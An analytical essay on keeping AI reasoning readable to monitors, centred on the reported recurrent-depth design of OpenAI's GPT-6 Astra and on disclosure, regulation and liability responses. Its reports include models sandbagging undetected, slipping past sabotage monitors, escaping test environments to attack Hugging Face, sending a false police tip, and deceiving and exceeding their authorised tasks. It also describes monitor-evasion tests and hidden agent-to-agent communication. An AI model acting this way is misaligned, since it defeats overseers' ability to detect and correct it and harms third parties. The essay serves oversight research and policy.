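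A norm without enforcement doesn't change any number in the table, but it can still raise *v* if a company that breaks it would be embarrassed or lose staff. Suppose switching to latent reasoning is worth 1 to a company, keeping readable reasoning is worth 0.8, and avoiding the reputational damage of breaking the norm is worth another 0.3. The norm raises the value of keeping readable reasoning to 1.1, so the company keeps it. But if latent reasoning improves until switching is worth 3, the company would switch despite the norm, even though nobody there had changed their mind about safety.

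Nobody knows how large the efficiency gain from switching to latent reasoning will be. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the people behind the policy report, describes an informal poll of technical safety researchers. Their median guess was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AGI arrives, though they disagreed enormously. The post's author suspected that companies would be unable to resist a gain of more than about three times.

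Companies also face this choice again with each new model, which gives an unenforced norm a better chance. Suppose *v* is zero, and each company stays readable until the other switches, then switches for good. A company that switches first gets 4 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 3 in every round, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, it can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) later rounds, so staying readable is at least as good as switching if *d* is at least 50%.

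This depends on the rival noticing immediately. If the switch stays secret for two rounds, the company collects its extra 1 in both, and *d* has to be at least 71% for the norm to hold. Developers keep their architectures secret, which is one reason researchers at Redwood Research want them to disclose how much latent reasoning their models can do. Such a norm is also weakest just before AGI, because a company that thinks its next model could decide the race sees little chance of another round and so has little reason to hold back. With more than two companies, each has to trust all the others, including those whose staff never signed anything.

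A government could fix some of this with a fine, which works in the same way as *v* and could make up the difference between what readable reasoning is worth to a company and what the company would gain by switching. Delaney and colleagues think voluntary agreements might be enough if that difference is small, but a larger one might need national rules or an international agreement.

Restraining companies could also create an overhang of the kind Christiano worried about, if the agreement collapses after a few years and they all pour computing power into latent reasoning at once. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* takes this danger seriously but still guesses that readable reasoning is worth trying to preserve. Delaney and colleagues also recommend that outside researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures, in case developers adopt them anyway.

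## September 2026: OpenAI's Astra tests the consensus

OpenAI had done more than any other developer to measure readable reasoning, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the July 2025 paper in favour of protecting it. On 1 September 2026, Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person who knew about its development. The technique had improved Astra's performance, but Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. Efrati wrote that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and that people inside OpenAI and across the industry were more worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

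### From 60 layers to 600,000 steps

Suppose an ordinary model has 60 layers, and its developer adds recurrent depth by looping the middle 20 four times. Information now passes once through the first 20 layers, four times through the middle 20 and once through the last 20, which makes

20 + (4 × 20) + 20 = 120 steps.

The model has no more parameters than before, but its opaque serial depth (the longest calculation it can do without writing anything readable) has doubled.

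Looping increases the computation per token, but it can still save money if the model writes fewer tokens. Suppose the ordinary model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem, or 60,000 layer-steps, and the looped model needs 400 tokens, or 48,000 layer-steps. The looped model uses 20% less computation, and a monitor has 60% less text to read. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, notes that such savings are valuable when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models.

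After its 120 steps, the looped model still has to write a token before it can continue the calculation, while a model that reasons in neuralese doesn't. If a 60-layer model could carry its internal numbers from the end of each pass into the start of the next for 10,000 passes, without relying on text, its longest unreadable calculation would be 60 × 10,000 = 600,000 steps, or 5,000 times as long as the looped model's.

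Researchers are already experimenting in this direction. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a model that carries its internal state across every token of the prompt and the answer. The model writes text as usual, but it also runs an unreadable calculation that gets longer with every token. Zhang says the design has not yet been shown to improve reasoning.

Looped models tend to get worse if they loop too many times, because later passes overwrite correct conclusions from earlier ones. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) addresses this by letting the model learn which earlier results to keep. A tiny model trained this way, with 7 million parameters, was still getting better at hard sudoku puzzles after more than 20,000 steps. Sudoku is very different from the work Astra does, but the result suggests that a developer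 who starts with a few loops may later have reason to add many more.

A layer is an imprecise unit for comparing designs, because some layers do more work than others. Redwood Research, building on a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, counts the longest chain of simple operations between one piece of text and the next. For a standard transformer this is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17).

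Here the width is how many numbers the model uses for each position, the length is how many tokens it reads, and both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. The formula uses logarithms because a computer can add up a long list in pairs, so adding 12,288 numbers takes only 14 rounds. For GPT-3, which had 96 layers and could read 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Redwood puts every open model that reasons in text below 17,000. A chain of 600,000 layers like GPT-3's would give about 50 million.

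Astra's own layer counts are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for Astra.

### The alarm and Pachocki's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reported. Greenblatt expected Astra to remain reliant on written reasoning, though less than earlier models. His biggest fear was that OpenAI would keep increasing the hidden part until nearly all the model's reasoning was hidden. He had just helped investigate a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. The investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

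Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". That night, Marcus (2026) used the 2025 paper as evidence against OpenAI in *Red Alert*. Thomas Larsen, who works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, pointed out that the scenario had put this step in March 2027, so AI development seemed to be ahead of it. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since rivals could copy the technique and take it further.

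Pachocki answered about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, before models were trained to reason at length in text. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, but if it has 100, Astra could have up to 200 steps according to Pachocki's statement. That is close to the looped model's 120 steps and far below 600,000. A model with 200 steps still has to write down most of a long calculation.

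Some critics changed their minds after Pachocki's clarification. Larsen, who had called the report "very bad if true", called the clarification "great news" because the increase in depth seemed to be minor. He still thought it very important that companies go no further until researchers have much better ways to align and understand models. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low "for now" and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard. Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about twice the depth of GPT-4, but thought the risk of a slippery slope to many loops was "super bad". Greenblatt was not fully reassured.

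A researcher known as xuan had thought from the beginning that people were overreacting. Xuan argued that looping does much the same as stacking more layers and has been around for years. Xuan promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to do the equivalent of about 100 full passes before each token, but doubted that anyone could train such a model.

Pachocki's figure is more reassuring about neuralese than about the trend in model depth. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) estimates that frontier models have stayed near 100 layers since GPT-3, while developers have increased the amount of written reasoning about 10,000-fold. A doubling of depth is therefore large, and Redwood Research considers it equivalent to years of ordinary growth. Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word for the figure.

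### How far monitorability fell

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card, and the argument about depth proved incomplete. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, in tests of whether a chain of thought reveals misbehaviour.

The change was especially large in the models' ability to control their written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March, OpenAI had welcomed low scores on this kind of test as good for monitoring.

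Astra could also solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers measure this ability by making a model answer immediately and checking how long people need for the problems it solves. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such tests on 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, with 43 sets of questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test on Astra with maths problems and estimated that it could solve those that take people up to about 30 minutes, by far the longest time for any OpenAI model it compared. AISI had little time for testing and warned that the estimate could be too high because Astra might have seen some of the questions in training. But The Stack reports that AISI's independent review supported OpenAI's account that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models.

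OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in a test without being noticed when researchers told it to, and that it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also considered Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. This is encouraging, but monitors that missed more misbehaviour would also flag less of it. The monitors OpenAI uses in practice check a model's actions as well as its thoughts, and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and by then worked at OpenAI, said they still worked reliably. That makes a large hidden problem less likely,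 at least in ordinary use.

By OpenAI's account, opaque serial depth had at most doubled since GPT-4, yet monitorability had fallen a great deal since Sol, a model only one generation older. Both can be true because opaque serial depth measures only how much a model *could* work out between one token and the next. Redwood's version of the measure counts even garbled text as readable, as long as the model first learned its words from human writing. A model can therefore become harder to monitor while its depth stays the same. Redwood recommends tracking both depth and monitorability.

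### Did the architecture cause it?

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the release, admits that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, so it is harder to keep training away from the reasoning.
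- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and controlling it.
- Better pretraining makes them much more capable before they write anything down.

He doesn't include recurrent depth. Korbak also attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or to direct training on the chain of thought. Across several generations of models, he had found that control over written reasoning correlated strongly with ability without written reasoning.

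Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion from outside the company. He argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In the previous generation, he notes, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to get close to Sol's performance, and nobody concluded that Sol's reasoning was hidden. He sees no evidence that looping caused Astra's drop in monitorability. Greater capability is a good explanation for Astra's shorter reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Astra has so much more control over what it writes.

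The scale of the change is the main reason to suspect another cause. One critic estimates that the earlier trend would have put Astra's limit without written reasoning at 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. A second reason is that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their chains of thought in OpenAI's March tests, but Astra's control increased during that training, according to Korbak. Something about the training, the data or the model must have changed, but it may not have been the looping. Redwood Research says only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

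OpenAI returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), whose authors include Pachocki and Korbak. The paper studies two rough indicators of monitorability: how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better pretraining and "some architectural changes" improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

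The study supports much of what Pachocki said in September, but it also identifies architecture as one of the causes in general. That doesn't show that architecture was an important cause in Astra.

The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI measures pretraining quality by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and that architectural improvements can add to the effect. Developers adopt recurrent depth because it makes models better. If recurrent depth lowered Astra's perplexity, some of the "jump in intelligence" came from the architecture.

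OpenAI could separate them by training two smaller models, one looped and one not, to the same perplexity and giving both the same reinforcement learning. If the looped model did much better without writing out its reasoning, that would show that recurrent depth reduces monitorability beyond its effect on general ability. OpenAI may well have done something like this, but it hasn't published such a comparison for Astra's design.

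AISI's evidence covers more than one company. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make frontier models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected when it warned about this in May. A broad decline fits OpenAI's view that capability is an important cause. It also suggests that the dispute over recurrent depth covers only part of the problem, because a developer could give up looping entirely and still lose much of its ability to monitor its models.

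Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's answer. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to get good scores from one. They tested the training on three models after researchers had deliberately made the models' reasoning less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. Nobody has shown that this training would work on a model like Astra.

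### Could overseers read the hidden reasoning instead?

Some people at OpenAI thought the alignment community was wrong to focus on defending readable chains of thought. Joshua Achiam argued that chains of thought had always been too fragile to depend on in the long term, and that any strategy based on keeping them readable would eventually fail. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that this was no reason to break a useful method early, when nothing was ready to replace it.

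The most obvious replacement is to monitor a model's internal numbers directly. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much monitoring ability is lost when reasoning moves out of the text, by comparing small models (about 1 billion parameters) that wrote out their reasoning with others that kept it in internal numbers. Each model answered maths or general knowledge questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". A monitor then had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer.

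For both kinds of model, the most consistently good monitor was a probe, a small program trained to recognise when the model relied on the hint, using the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer. On maths, a monitor that read the written reasoning could do as well, because the steps often didn't lead to the answer. The researchers also translated the hidden reasoning into text, and a monitor trained on the translations could match the probe on maths but not on general knowledge. How well a model could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether it reasoned in text.

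The result is mildly encouraging for overseeing models with latent reasoning, but it provides little evidence about the danger that worries Greenblatt. The reasoning in these models was very short, and relying on a hint takes little thought. The probe also learned from labelled examples, and no developer has a large collection of real, labelled AI plots. The monitors got worse on general knowledge when the questions came from a different source. Outside investigators also need much deeper access to run a probe than to read a transcript.

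Greenblatt didn't expect methods based on a model's internals to be strong enough within a year. He thought they might overtake chain-of-thought monitoring in that time only because the chains of thought had become nearly useless. AISI also concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

### Did the consensus fail?

The case that it did is simple. Pachocki and five colleagues at OpenAI signed a paper warning that new architectures could make models harder to monitor. About a year later, OpenAI released Astra, which has one of the features the paper warned about. According to The Information, the paper cited research describing a similar technique. OpenAI released Astra despite finding that monitorability had decreased substantially, whatever the cause.

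The signatories had also asked developers to be open about such changes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote that request. But the public first heard about Astra's design from an anonymous source, two days before the system card came out, and Pachocki gave his one figure about depth only after the leak. He promised more details later.

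The paper asked companies only to think before adopting such designs, and OpenAI seems to have done so before proceeding with a small amount of recurrence. Critics who said the company had crossed a red line were relying on a stronger norm than anyone had signed. This weakens the charge of hypocrisy, but it also reveals a problem with the consensus. The norm permits a little recurrence without saying how much, so nobody has a clear point at which to object to the next increase.

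Those who think the consensus worked can point first to OpenAI's response. Its researchers told Kahn and others that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay readable. Pachocki gave a figure for depth, the quantity safety researchers had been urging companies to watch, and called preserving readable reasoning a core goal of OpenAI's research. He could instead have defended Astra by its performance or argued that chains of thought no longer mattered. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a truly recurrent model at full scale would be among the darkest in AI so far, and that he hoped companies would agree never to do it.

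OpenAI also promised in the system card that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carried over to new situations. It tested monitorability in detail, published results that made its new model look worse, and let AISI check some of them. Few companies would do this for a concern they considered unimportant. The outcry also shows that degrading monitoring further would hurt OpenAI's reputation and perhaps lead some staff to leave.

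The second reading seems more accurate about how OpenAI talks and what it measures. It is much less certain whether the consensus changed the architecture, as the three tests of influence show.

**Did OpenAI choose differently than it otherwise would have?** OpenAI says it did, but there are ordinary reasons to use only a few loops. Each extra loop raises the cost of every token, and models with many loops have been hard to train. Xuan correctly predicted modest looping from the difficulty of training alone, without assuming any restraint. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal experiments. If deeper versions of Astra performed better for the same cost and OpenAI rejected them, it gave up performance, but if performance levelled off at about twice the depth of GPT-4, it chose the best model available.

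Anthropic and Google don't publish the depth of their leading models either, so they can't serve as a comparison. Raschka discusses several looped models from other developers, including Ouro from the Chinese company ByteDance. These show that the technique appeals to companies with less exposure to the alignment community, but they are small research models, so they don't indicate how many loops OpenAI would have chosen for a flagship.

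OpenAI's staff say that safety was the reason for the decision, and the concern that Efrati reported inside the company makes this more believable. Pachocki also writes that when OpenAI decided in 2024 to hide the chain of thought from users, protecting it was a bigger priority than stopping competitors from copying it. But readable reasoning is also commercially useful, so a company with no interest in safety might protect it too, up to a point. Records of the decision from before the leak would be much better evidence than statements made while OpenAI was under attack. They might also show whether anyone cited the 2025 paper or the industry's advice from January 2026.

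Three months is too short to tell whether the choice held once it meant giving up efficiency. The pressure to go deeper will probably grow. Vegesna and Dahal found that their deeper models used computing power 1.6 times as efficiently in small experiments, and they project a gain of 3.1 times at the scale of a frontier model. That is a very long extrapolation, and they favour networks with up to ten million layers. But if the projection is even roughly right, the gain would be large enough that one person working on policy for readable reasoning expected companies to stop resisting deeper models.

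OpenAI hasn't said publicly where its limit is. To check whether it had kept its promise, an outsider would need the depth of each new model, its monitorability on the same tests, and a figure that OpenAI had committed to in advance. The promise also covers monitoring, not depth, so OpenAI could loop a model many more times without breaking the promise, as long as the model still passed its tests or the company had found another way to show that it was safe.

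## 2023 to December 2026: public pressure, employee dissent and regulation

OpenAI set its own limit on how much worse monitoring may get, and it can change that limit without outside approval. Since 2023, campaigners, employees and governments have tried to hold developers to firmer commitments. Most wanted companies to slow down, hold back a release or disclose more, and very few addressed how a model should work internally.

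| Date | Campaign or rule | What it mainly tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Pace |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Disclosure, to a regulator |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Disclosure, to the state and the public |
| October 2025 | Statement against superintelligence | Pace |
| September 2026 | Company heads' calls to slow down | Pace |
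| September 2026 | White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Pace |

### Asking for a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the 2023 letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They asked every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also wanted existing systems to become more interpretable and transparent, but didn't favour any particular design.

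No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. This was probably OpenAI's normal schedule rather than a response to the letter, since the company had spent about half a year testing GPT-4 between training and release.

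In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter and stronger statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, but none of the heads of the leading developers. Six days after the statement's release, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

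The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI changed their position in September 2026 and called for slower development within a few days of each other, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. In one attack, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a deal with China that would require safety tests before release and put a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development. It would also let the two countries pause together if the risks grew too high.

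Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Both companies still released new models. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Companies finish most of the work on a model well before they release it, so these releases don't prove that the calls were insincere, but a slowdown would have been hard to see from outside.

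Campaigners had petitioned for much the same thing for over three years without visible effect, and one summer of embarrassing break-ins achieved more. The campaigners may have made a slowdown easier to suggest once there was evidence, but it's hard to tell. Either way, the companies slowed the training of their existing designs.

Governments also responded to the incidents. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for all AI, with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and may or may not require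 auditors to check how readable a model's reasoning is.

Other campaigners attacked a company's reputation directly. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because in February it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic could at least restore those commitments in response, but they also concerned the pace of development.

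### Resignations, firings and a shelved model

Employees have more direct influence, because companies compete hard for them and they know what the companies leave out of their public accounts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported a surge in public attention to the danger. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

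On 8 October Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Anthropic was founded on the opposite reasoning. The advice has an obvious drawback for influencing architecture, because the people who can object to an opaque design while it is still an experiment are nearly all employees. Outsiders heard about Astra's design two days before its release. A mass resignation might frighten a company into changing course, but a few resignations at a time mostly remove the people who would have objected.

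The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had signed Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper on protecting readable reasoning. When they signed it, Korbak and Wang worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR,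 the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher could break a rule about sensitive information while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. There is no public evidence that the firings were related to Astra's architecture, and Korbak had even defended OpenAI's monitoring in September. OpenAI also did not visibly cut METR off, since on 22 October METR published the results of an attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitors. Still, a company that wanted its staff to speak freely to outside evaluators would have been unwise to handle the matter this way.

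The best example that autumn of safety evidence changing a company's plans was OpenAI's decision to abandon the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

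OpenAI lost a product launch over this, which is better evidence of sincerity than any statement. It also had a commercial reason, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, especially three months after the Hugging Face incident. The company lost little, since it had a stronger model on sale by the middle of November. The decision concerned one release, and developers usually try to fix faults like those reported with more training, not with a new architecture.

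A model held back from release still runs inside the company. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

According to LawAI's explainer for technical staff, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law sets no minimum safety standard and doesn't specify what a summary must contain. Its threshold for reporting incidents is so high that the Hugging Face break-in probably didn't meet it.

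One provision of SB 53 could matter a great deal for architecture. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and their commitments in it are binding until they change the framework. LawAI therefore suggests that technical staff press their employers to include detailed commitments. An employee who cared about readable reasoning could ask for the framework to limit hidden reasoning. The company could still remove the limit later, but it would have to do so openly, and breaking the limit before then would be illegal.

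### Making developers report how deep their models are

Nine days after the Astra story broke, Ryan Greenblatt and two colleagues published Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks companies for three things.

1. **Verified reports on depth.** Companies would work with outside evaluators to report the opaque serial depth of their models.
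2. **Evidence about monitorability.** Companies would publish what they know about how it varies with architecture and training, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months.
3. **A policy on latent reasoning.** Each company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

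The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes. Redwood's reason is that a company can abandon an architecture much more easily while it is still a research project than after building a flagship model on it. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and how many researchers each company devotes to such designs, which would reveal a change of direction before any model appeared.

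In the experiments, evaluators would give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and test whether it can complete the harmful one without a monitor noticing. They would first tell the model to avoid getting caught, then search for the prompt that works best, and finally train it to evade the monitor, in case it had been deliberately underperforming.

Redwood also suggests a way to investigate how much of a fall in monitorability comes from architecture and how much from general ability, a question the Astra dispute left open. Suppose that in earlier models every 10-point rise in overall ability came with a 6-point rise in ability without written reasoning. If a new architecture raises overall ability by 10 points and ability without written reasoning by 15, something other than general progress is probably responsible for the extra 9 points. Companies could run this comparison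 on small models before choosing a design.

Measuring depth alone does not detect some ways of hiding information. A transformer stores internal numbers for the text it has already processed, and several agents could share some of these numbers instead of sending each other written messages. Redwood points out that this might let them communicate in a form people can't read while adding very little depth. It therefore also wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or keep shared memories in this form.

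In November 2026, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman published an expanded version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They argue that monitoring depends on five conditions, and propose what developers should disclose about each.

| What has to be true | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The model has to write out complex reasoning | Access to the full text and details of the architecture, for approved outsiders |
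| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the real calculation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful actions that get past it |
| Reading the text helps | How much better the monitor does than one that sees only actions |

Each condition depends on the earlier ones, so a failure early on makes the later scores misleading. A model could write legible English while doing its important work outside the text. Davies and Bearman therefore ask for architectural details as well as the text, although they gave architecture a lower score when they rated 21 possible disclosures on how informative and practical each would be.

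They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report. All three fully disclose how much the chain of thought helps a monitor, and all three are rated "partial" on the other four items. The paper concludes that the full set is feasible because at least one company has reported each item. That conclusion seems a bit generous for architecture, where partial disclosure can mean very little. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share such details with evaluators when they are highly relevant to risk, but warns that they could leak.

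Davies and Bearman acknowledge that disclosure doesn't guarantee that developers will preserve monitorability. Their example is Astra, which OpenAI released along with unfavorable findings about its monitorability. US Senator Chris Van Hollen then pressed Altman for answers. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough, but Astra was a weak test because the pressure began two days before release, too late for OpenAI to redesign the model. OpenAI could anticipate the outcry when it planned its later models, so their depth would be better evidence, but it isn't known outside the company.

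Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind go further in *The case for reasoning transparency*. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, they want developers to commit to preserving transparent architectures, possibly backed by regulation. A company that moved away from written reasoning would first have to show that its models hadn't become harder to monitor. This would constrain developers' choice of architecture, including at Google DeepMind.

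### What the EU code requires

European law already requires some of this. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, a company must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time the model goes on sale in the EU.

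The report has to describe the model's architecture in general terms, explain how it differs from the company's earlier models, and justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable. Another part covers anything about the model that changes the wider picture of risk. The code's examples include a new architecture that makes AI markedly more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. Astra would seem to need an entry for the first. Whether it needs one for the second is less clear, because a model can write legible text that gives a monitor less information than it used to.

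Constantin fairly describes the code as turning the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing with the AI Office. But the code sets no maximum depth and no minimum score for monitorability, so a company can comply by describing an opaque design accurately and arguing that its risks are acceptable. The filing is also confidential, apart from any summary the company publishes. It isn't due until the model is nearly on the market, whereas Redwood wants the information years earlier in the engineering process.

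Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and restrict a model's sale. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. If officials decided that an architecture made a model's risks unacceptable, they could in principle keep the model out of Europe. They would need enough technical evidence to overrule the company's own justification, and the disclosures that Redwood wants would be the obvious source.

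### Holding someone responsible for a hidden decision

Courts can also make an opaque design costly. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies must not make AI more capable by giving up the ability to scrutinise it. They start from the summer's incidents, including the agents that attacked Hugging Face over several days and Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department.

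Legal responsibility often depends on why someone acted. Sending the police false information by mistake is very different from doing it to get someone arrested. If an AI agent sends the false information, a readable chain of thought may show which case this resembles and whether the developer's instructions led to it. If the reasoning is hidden, investigators have only the agent's actions and whatever the company says about them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, had already proposed that developers design agents to obey the law, and raised the concern that agents as competent as human experts could commit the kinds of crimes people commit using computers. Checking whether an agent obeys the law is harder if nobody can tell what it was trying to do.

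However, courts can't read people's minds either. They infer intent from conduct, and could do the same for an AI. Its developer can also rerun it in the same situation many times. A chain of thought can be misleading too, so readable reasoning isn't essential to accountability, but it is often the best evidence available, as it was in the Hugging Face investigation.

A court could also treat opacity as the developer's choice. In many American product cases, an injured person can win by showing that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer design. A company that had a readable model nearly as good as its opaque one would be more vulnerable to such a claim, even if no regulator had specified an architecture in advance.

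Whether this would change a design depends on the sums involved. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that causes $20 billion of harm, and that a developer would have to pay for it 80% of the time with an opaque model but only 30% of the time with a readable one. The opaque design then costs an extra

0.01 × $20 billion × (0.8 − 0.3) = $100 million a year.

If it also cut a $40 billion annual computing bill by 20%, it would save $8 billion a year. Liability would have to be 80 times as large to cancel that out. Liability could grow that much after a catastrophe, but that would be a late stage at which to choose an architecture.

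### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

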